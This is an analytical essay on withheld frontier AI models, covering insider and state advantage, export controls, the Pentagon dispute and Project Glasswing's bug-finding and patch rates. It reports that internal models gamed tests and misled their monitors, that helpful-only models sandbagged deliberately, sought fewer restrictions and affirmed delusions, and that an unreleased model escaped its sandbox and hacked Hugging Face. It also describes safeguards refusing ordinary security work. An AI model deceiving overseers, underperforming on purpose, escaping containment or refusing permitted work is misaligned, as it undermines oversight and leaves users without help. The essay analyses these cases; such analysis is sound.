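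The pause widens the range of capabilities the public lacks. When Anthropic trusts its classifiers, it can withhold exploits and virology and release everything else. When it doesn't, it withholds the entire model, including any improvements in accounting, law or medicine. Weak safeguards can therefore broaden the gap, though better ones can narrow it again. The public still has Fable 5.2, so the size of the new gap depends on how much better the unreleased models are.

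Unreleased models seem to be a good deal better than public ones. Axios reported on a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen people familiar with it. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones altogether. According to the same article, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

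The employees' main worry was that nobody can fully control these models. Training can teach a model to game its tests, and some of the strongest internal systems gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Davidson and his co-authors, writing about coups, fear almost the reverse, that a few people will control the models too well. Keeping the models internal makes that second worry worse, and it may not do much for the employees' worry. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

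Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes a compromise under consideration, in which a company would offer advanced models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Outsiders would get some of the benefit, but the company would then control access for scientists and businesses as well as for defenders.

In September, when Amodei first called for the industry to slow down, Elon Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against this combination of continued research and withheld capabilities.

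Anthropic has voluntarily barred any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it. The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one, but it applies only to that kind of research, so it would not delay an executive who wanted to use the model as a political adviser or a hacker.

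### What could hold insiders back

Competition is the most obvious restraint. Amodei says in the same essay that the leading American companies' models are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic's executives misused their best model, people at OpenAI and Google would have similar models.

A similar capability at OpenAI does not help a parliament unless OpenAI lets the parliament use it. The people who would have to resist a coup are legislators, judges, officers and journalists, and most of them have only the public versions of AI models. In blocked domains such as writing exploits, an insider's advantage over them could be the whole difference between the public and unrestricted versions, even if rival companies have nearly equal capabilities. Defensive products that find and repair software flaws for ordinary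 business customers reduce this advantage somewhat. Forethought proposes reducing it further by giving trusted people outside the company the same access as its executives, and by having armies buy AI from several suppliers.

The authors also doubt that leads will stay short. Training costs are rising, and a government might merge the leading projects into one, which they advise against unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A four-month lead would then be like the difference between GPT-2, which could barely hold a topic, and ChatGPT. The estimate is about something that has never happened, so it should not carry much weight by itself, but it shows why a lead that looks harmless now might not stay that way.

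The report also proposes that companies monitor their own staff by logging internal use and reviewing it in light of each person's job, since a penetration test is less suspicious when a security engineer runs it than when the head of sales does. Several people would have to approve dangerous work, and projects that use a lot of computing power would need more approvals. Reviewers would have to look for patterns over many sessions, because a single hour of coup planning can look like lobbying.

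Whether this works depends on who can turn it off. A wrongly set flag left Anthropic's biological-weapons filters and logs off for contractors for about eleven months, with no malicious intent. An executive who wanted the logs off could disable them more easily than that mistake did, so the report recommends security that holds even against senior executives.

Outside observers would make it harder to turn controls off in secret. In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI said it would too. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have only partly kept that promise. They let evaluators in, but don't let them see everything a senior employee can, because they have trade secrets to protect and find full access expensive and annoying.

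Forethought acknowledges that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these controls. But it argues that many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so controls that remove easy opportunities would prevent a large share of attempts. Some controls are also written into contracts with governments, which neither side can change alone. The argument about easy opportunities seems right for opportunists, but it is less reassuring about a determined founder who controls the board. In that case, Forethought is relying on other powerful people to notice in time and object.

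The unrestricted models may themselves be unreliable accomplices. Researchers who tested several helpful-only models found a range of faults:

- Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes wished for fewer restrictions on itself, and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests.
- Helpful-only Sonnet 4, helpful-only Opus 4.5 and two altered versions of the Chinese model Qwen tended to agree with users who expressed delusions.
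- Most of the models went on helping with harmful requests even when their operator had told them to refuse.

When the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models only to stop refusing, many of the same problems appeared. Similar training on harmless material did not make the models egregiously misaligned, so the training against refusal was probably the cause. A model that affirms a plotter's mistaken belief that the army secretly supports him would be a poor adviser. The helpful-only Mythos 5 variant also showed signs of holding back twice in Anthropic's weapons tests.

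One of the faults, however, might suit a plotter. The researchers gave models an arithmetic test along with information that a high score would interfere with a goal they had been assigned. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly much more often than the ordinary version, and its written reasoning put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The paper on coups warns that a secretly loyal model could hide its abilities in this way to serve the goals of whoever instructs it.

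The faults can also be partly fixed. The researchers wrote a description of a consistent helpful-only character and trained models on it, which reduced most of the problems. However, the models still often agreed with delusions, and one version of the method made deliberate underperformance more common. Unreliability may slow an insider down for a while, but it is not a dependable safeguard. An insider willing to put up with some refusals can also avoid the faults of helpful-only training by using the ordinary model with its classifiers switched off.

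The most thorough remedy in the report is for companies not to train guardrail-free models. Companies need such models to measure how dangerous their AI is, so the report suggests fine-tuning a model for one particular evaluation, restricting who can use it, and perhaps deleting it afterwards. This would rule out some of Anthropic's current practices, such as using helpful-only models for routine work on other models. But the company would still have the weights, and anyone able to fine-tune them could make a new unrestricted version. The report therefore raises the possibility of logging all fine-tuning and automatically testing every resulting model, but warns that someone might train a model to pass the test.

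## The case that the gap strengthens states with privileged access

Government hackers have probably already used a model that Anthropic withholds from the public, whereas no company insider has staged a coup with an AI model. The hackers are also better placed than any AI company to gain power from such a model, because an intelligence agency has targets, staff who can interpret stolen data, and legal permission to break into foreign computers. If safeguards keep its rivals from getting the same help, the agency's lead over them grows.

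Almost all the evidence concerns the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters.

### What the NSA has done with Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. Most of what the public knows about its work with Mythos comes from anonymous sources. In April 2026, Axios cited two of them in *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, reporting that the agency was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using the model. Most other organisations with access were searching their own systems for weaknesses.

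In June the Financial Times reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, helping it use and customise Mythos for offensive cyber operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The newspaper's sources, two people familiar with the arrangement, thought the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. They did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations or only setting the model up.

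The NSA seems to have moved towards offence in steps. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* describes the agency starting with its own systems, moving on to flaws in Microsoft's, and only then exploring attacks. The Microsoft step shows how hard it is to separate defence from offence. Governments worldwide run Microsoft software, so the NSA can report a flaw for repair or keep it to break into someone else's network, and an outsider can't tell which it has done.

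On 11 June, Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. The agency declined to comment, but a US official confirmed that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

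Warner was repeating a conversation, and others remember or interpret it differently. Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, quoted the remark in an article and later regretted not adding caveats. In Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Joshi warns against taking the remark literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. He also passed on an unnamed official's view that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that the official said the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack their own organisation's networks.

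Such testers may know a lot about the network before they start, so the speed of the test is poor evidence of how quickly Mythos could get into a Chinese ministry. It is better evidence of a defensive advantage, since the US government had a chance to fix those weaknesses before a foreign service found them.

A government can also benefit from an AI company's work without running the model itself. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. One reason it gave was that AI companies had told the US government about discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026) quotes the announcement, which did not identify the companies, the encryption or the discoveries.

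In a calmer statement the same day, the NSA and two other government bodies judged that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to that encryption. The secret therefore probably has modest immediate value. Still, American officials know which encryption has a problem, while a foreign government that read the announcement learned only that one exists.

### Uneven access within one government

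The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian body that helps American banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves. It had no access to Mythos Preview in April, according to two anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. The NSA had access, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly evaluating the model, and the Treasury was still negotiating for access.

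Nobody has explained why CISA went without Mythos. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do, so ignorance was not the reason. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce under the Trump administration, and Axios raises the possibility that this turmoil slowed it down. An agency that breaks into foreign networks had the model before the one that advises hospitals and water companies, so the advantage went to one well-connected part of the state rather than to the state as a whole.

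This unevenness has since lessened. In December Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available on an Amazon cloud service for US government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Public-sector security teams can apply if they pass Anthropic's verification programme and meet extra conditions. Approved customers can also use Mythos there on material covered by US arms-export rules.

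### The executive order of 2 June

In June the government started formalizing these arrangements. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs several agencies to create a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

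A developer can then volunteer to give the federal government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The order's 30 days of government access come before release to trusted partners, not before public release as news reports often said, so the government's lead over the public could be much longer than a month. A company might give the government a model for 30 days and then limit it to chosen defenders for two months, about as long as the public waited for Fable 5 after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The government would then have had the model for three months before the public could sign up for even a restricted version.

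The signed order is milder than a May draft, which would have allowed up to 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some people in the industry had wanted 14 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly bars using this part of it to create a compulsory licence or approval process for new models.

Most of the order is about defence. It directs officials to help state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

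But the early-access provision does not limit the government to defence or testing. It refers to "use" requirements and leaves their content to the framework that agencies and developers work out together. It also does not specify whether the government gets a helpful-only model, a trusted-access version or the version the company means to release. Those details determine whether the NSA spends the 30 days examining the model or using it for hacking.

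The window also matters for power inside the United States. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that it gives parts of the executive branch privileged access, while legislatures often lack both the access and the expertise to oversee what officials do. Companies cannot easily provide that oversight instead, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. The article's worst case is the kind of coup that Forethought's earlier report describes. A less extreme result is that the government can monitor citizens more cheaply, while Congress and the courts struggle to oversee how it does so.

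### The June export controls

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that promised a voluntary system, the Commerce Department compelled Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the Commerce Department's order unprecedented. The government issued it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one of Fable 5's hacking safeguards.

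The ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. It said publicly that the security concern did not justify the order, but complied the same day.

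| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Anyone | A small group of defenders |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | US organisations the government had approved |
| From 1 July | Anyone | Approved US organisations, with others to follow after talks with the government |

An order meant to keep the models from foreigners also cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, two anonymous sources told Defense One. One of them thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. Joshi's official said the red teams lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing. If that is right, some of the government's most sensitive security testing depended on membership of a company's partner programme, and the government accidentally cut it off.

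The administration lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, working closely with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. The episode changed what the public version would do, and for a while the gap in capabilities was wider than Anthropic had originally chosen.

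Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" is striking because an executive order had recently disclaimed any approval requirement. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

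The White House had influenced who could use the unrestricted model before. When Glasswing had about 50 members, Anthropic wanted to admit roughly 70 more companies, and the White House said no, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Some officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. If they were right, each new customer would have competed with the NSA for that capacity.

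The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* goes further and suggests that the government was trying to monopolise the capability. That seems too strong, because Glasswing later grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries after weeks of work with the government. The events fit better with a government that wanted to control the list of members, but not necessarily to be the only one on it.

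The US government can thus overrule Anthropic on who gets which version, at least for a few weeks, and can require its agreement before Anthropic widens access. It is uncertain how long that power will last. Straight Arrow News describes the order as the first American export control applied directly to an AI model rather than to hardware, and notes that its legal basis is contested. Anthropic did not challenge the order in court before the government backed down. The power also doesn't extend abroad. Washington can order Anthropic to switch off Mythos, but it can't order a Chinese company to withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

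### The Pentagon's demand for a model without its maker's limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerns a different kind of restriction. The military already had Claude and wanted to use it without Anthropic's conditions.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the federal court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to drop those as well. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work. Hegseth warned that the government might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining goods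 essential to national security, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose the designation. The other threat is more relevant to the balance of power, because carrying it out would give the government an unrestricted model without the company's consent. Nobody yet knows whether the courts would let the government use the act in this way.

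The same ruling shows that the military faced few technical limits to begin with. Since March 2025 it had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. These models have a monitor that only records how risky each prompt looks, instead of classifiers that can block requests, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations, so if similar terms cover Mythos, the hacking the Financial Times described would break neither of Anthropic's two rules.

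Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Once the military runs a model on its own systems, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. If an official breached the contract by using Claude for mass surveillance, the company would probably learn of it through press reports.

In September an appeals court in Washington took a different view of how much control Anthropic has, upholding a separate designation under a different law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contract "through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. The majority counted such training as "manipulating" the product, whatever the motive, according to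 National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

Both courts have a point, because Anthropic can train refusals into a model's weights before delivery but has no control over the model afterwards. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had some prompts refused because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped arrange a suitable alternative.

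Refusals built into a model's weights limit what a state can do with it, but a state can find them if it tests the model properly. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. They can reject a model that refuses too much or ask for a different one.

Anthropic has won one case and lost the other, and the one it lost was still open in November. Lin ruled in August that the government's other designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling against it. The company argues that that ruling lets the Pentagon punish American firms for refusing its demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to deny the request, saying the case raises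 no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Two days later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management. That list is broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

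The ban may not have hurt the Pentagon much. Hegseth told Anthropic that plenty of other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI did add some safety clauses after a public backlash, according to Tom's Hardware, and the Pentagon accepted them. A company's conditions restrain a state only when the company's model is much better than the alternatives. Mythos may be that much better, which would explain why the NSA kept using it throughout the dispute.

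### Allies and excluded countries

Britain seemed to have a privileged position in April, when the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos Preview through the country's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Two months later the export order cut the institute off, even though Straight Arrow News describes it as one of the world's leading organisations for such testing.

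While the order was in force, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) publicly warned that frontier AI could sharply change cyber threats within months. The order meanwhile barred citizens of the other four countries from using two of the best tools for dealing with those threats.

Allies were also the last to regain full access. A business in Paris or Toronto could use Fable 5 again on 1 July, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over when its international partners could return to Mythos 5. A foreign government that relies on the trusted-access version therefore depends on decisions it does not control, made by a company and by another state with its own priorities.

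This dependence weakens an ally's sovereignty in practice. Suppose a defence ministry cuts its team of code reviewers because Mythos can do much of their work. If Washington then withdraws the model, the ministry can't quickly rehire the team. To guard against this, it could keep more staff than it needs, pay for a second supplier or run an open-weight model on its own computers. No foreign official could turn off the open-weight model, though it might find fewer flaws.

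Countries that Washington regards as adversaries don't have access to Mythos, so their concern is what the NSA might do with it. In August, the Russian security site SecurityLab published Antipov (2026), *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, under a headline alleging that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks. One trade-press report is weak evidence that this happened, but it does suggest how the arrangement looks from Moscow, where Anthropic's safeguards must seem less like a safety measure than a way to reserve a weapon for the United States. A government that sees the safeguards this way has a strong reason to build its own unrestricted model and little reason to put safeguards on it.

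### Why the advantage may be smaller than it looks

A state that already has excellent hackers may gain less from Mythos than the headlines suggest. More than 100 security experts and executives who asked the government to lift the export order described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones. They had a reason to play down the danger, since they wanted the models back, but their request also suggests that the models make a difference.

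Anthropic says Mythos 5 surpasses all but the most skilled human experts. The NSA presumably employs some of those top experts, and the model would mainly help them do more work rather than better work. Booz Allen, a consultancy that took part in Anthropic's pilot programme, says one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, spread over 138 code repositories, in 12 days. According to unwire.hk, reviews of that size had previously taken a larger team several months. This was a defensive review of systems the analyst could inspect freely, and breaking into a hostile network is harder. But if attacks speed up by even a fraction as much, an agency could go after many targets it now ignores for lack of staff.

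Rivals are also building their own models. Semafor puts the best open-source systems less than a year behind the frontier. China can use those without Anthropic's permission, and its intelligence services may have better models that they don't publish. The NSA's advantage could therefore be quite small over China, but much larger over a country with few hackers and no AI industry.

Privileged access can also be withdrawn, as the NSA discovered in June. How much a withdrawal hurts a government depends on where the model runs. A company can immediately end a government's access to a model on the company's servers, but it can't interfere with a copy running on the government's own classified systems, as Anthropic told the appeals court in a brief described in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026).

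Anthropic can still refuse to supply the next model. Claude models do not receive updates like ordinary software, so the government's copy would not improve after delivery. It might be good enough for months of spying, but it would lose its advantage as rivals released better models and defenders fixed the flaws it could find.

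## The case that withholding gives defenders a head start

If the people who maintain critical software get the strongest hacking model first, they can fix the flaws it finds before attackers have anything as good. Once customers install a fix, neither the NSA nor a criminal gang can use that flaw against them. On this view, the gap between what defenders and the public can do with AI is large and useful, and it protects everyone who relies on the software, including people who will never use the model.

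Anthropic is the main advocate of this view. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that restricting Mythos gave defenders "a window of time" to fix flaws before similar models reached the public or malicious actors.

### Why a few months could matter

During the head start, defenders have to find a flaw, confirm that it is real and report it to the maintainer, the person or company responsible for the software. The maintainer then has to write and release a patch, and users have to install it. Meanwhile, other companies are training models as good as the withheld one, and somebody may eventually release one without safeguards. The head start protects users from a flaw only if they install the patch before an attacker with an equally good model finds the flaw.

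Suppose attackers are eight months behind. If defenders need one month to find a flaw, one to confirm and report it, two to patch it and two to get the patch installed, users are safe with two months to spare. If the report first waits six months in a queue, the attackers win. A model that finds flaws twice as fast saves two weeks in either case, and it also makes the queue longer. (These figures are invented.)

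The Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP concluded in a joint report described by CyberScoop that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

The head start helps defenders most with unreleased code. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many companies with early access use the model to check new software before they ship it. A flaw they catch at that stage never needs a patch, and attackers never get a chance to use it.

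### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

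Mythos Preview's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Maintainers had patched both before the announcement.

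By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, which would bring the total to roughly 200. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Ten days later, the American export order forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 from everyone, including partners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration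 across the security industry. Partners lost two weeks of access, which matters if the point of the programme is to use a few months well.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then given vetted security teams looser safeguards only on less capable models. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, it also published a much larger count of verified flaws, at least 129,000 found by partners between April and July. More than 33,000 of the flaws found so far were rated high or critical. That count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

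### How many flaws got fixed

An attacker can still exploit a flaw that a defender has found but not fixed. The number of patches is therefore a better measure than the number of flaws found, and it is much smaller.

The best data cover Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

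| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had thus patched about 12% of what Anthropic reported to them. This figure somewhat understates the programme's success, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some of them are surely false alarms. If all of those were false, and all the patches were for the 1,862 reports that outside firms had vetted, the share would be about a third. The true share is probably somewhere in between. Anthropic also points out that users may not have installed the patches that were released.

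Critics often quote a lower number. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes, only 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since then. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied. The larger number is better for judging the head start. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its post with an advertisement for its products.

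Even 629 is a poor result for seven months. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count: many reports were recent, it had probably missed some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason has weakened since then, though Anthropic is still sending new reports. Maintainer overload is still as strong a reason as it was. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, even though a serious flaw took only two weeks to patch on average, so they seem to be short of people more than of solutions.

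False alarms use up the same people's time. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, curl had published 34 of them by early November. Of those, it had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and not yet assessed nine. Experts have examined curl for decades, so it may have fewer serious flaws left than most projects, but someone still had to review the 19 rejected reports.

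Glasswing partners probably do better, because they can assign paid staff to their own code. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in one version of Firefox and fixed them all, and a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. But Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the partners in Anthropic's survey disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of the 129,000 is still unpatched, and that share matters more to the head-start argument than any number Anthropic has published.

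Defenders can also fix many flaws with public models. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, customers used Opus 4.7, which was available to anyone, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Open-source maintainers, working largely from Mythos's findings, patched fewer than a third as many in seven months. Owning the code and having staff to repair it seems to have mattered more than having the withheld model.

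The security technologist Bruce Schneier goes further. His *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust claims it won't document. If Schneier is right about the model, withholding it gave defenders no extra time, since attackers could find the same flaws with other models. The evidence leans against him on this point. XBOW, a security company that tested Mythos Preview on attacks against websites, reported a significant improvement over all existing models. His objection about secrecy was stronger in June than it would be now, because Anthropic's ledger contains a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Outsiders still have to wait for the details, but they can then check that Anthropic hasn't altered them.

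Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was overblown, but a successful head start would also leave attackers few flaws to exploit. According to Todd, VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 show attackers exploiting flaws found with AI at roughly the same rate as other flaws, which is hard to count as evidence for either side.

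### Amodei's six to twelve months

On 5 May Amodei said organisations had six to 12 months to fix their software before Chinese models equalled Mythos, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. On that estimate, they would have until some point between early November 2026 and early May 2027. Digital Today reports that he based the estimate on how far Chinese models were behind Anthropic's. In June Anthropic gave the same range for "many other AI companies" and warned that they might release their models without safeguards.

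The early end of the range has now passed, and it is not clear that a Chinese model has caught up. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but that doesn't mean they can find and exploit flaws as well as Mythos.

American competitors caught up sooner. OpenAI was already giving verified defenders a specialised hacking model in April, the month Glasswing began. Anthropic's own ordinary models caught up as well. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described Opus 5.5 as the company's most capable cyber model yet. The model Glasswing partners had received six months earlier was therefore no longer the best Anthropic could offer them, so developers have to renew this kind of head start with every release.

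Even if Amodei is right about China, he may have overestimated how much time defenders had. An attacker doesn't need a model as good as Mythos to do damage. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* mentions that Google had already confirmed the first case of real attackers using an AI-developed exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

Open-source maintainers seem unlikely to patch most of the reported flaws even by the late end of the range. They have patched about 90 a month since April. At that rate, they would have fixed fewer than 1,200 by May 2027, and Anthropic has already reported more than 5,000. This estimate excludes the partners' own products, where patching may be much faster.

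### Defenders who did not get the model

Giving 200 organisations a head start leaves out nearly everyone who defends a computer network. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks thinks a capability that only 200 organisations have "barely moves the needle for the industry", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic more or less agrees, and wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Some of the 200 make software that millions of others run, so their patches protect people outside the programme, but those patches don't help a hospital investigate a recent intrusion.

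From June the hospital could use Fable 5, but its safeguards interfered with security work. SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* reports complaints from two security researchers. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, said the model refused anything even "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. These complaints support Anthropic's admission at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

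Cisco Talos calls the burden that refusals place on defenders the "safety penalty". When a model refuses to unscramble malware or explain how an exploit works, an analyst has to do the job by hand, and there may be no time for that during an attack. Attackers can avoid this by choosing an open-weight model that rarely refuses, or by modifying one so that it stops refusing.

The group's best example comes from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model, running without its guardrails for a test, escaped its sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based model to help investigate, but the model refused. Staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and the switch delayed their response. They had this option because hosting such models is their business, whereas most companies would have had no substitute ready.

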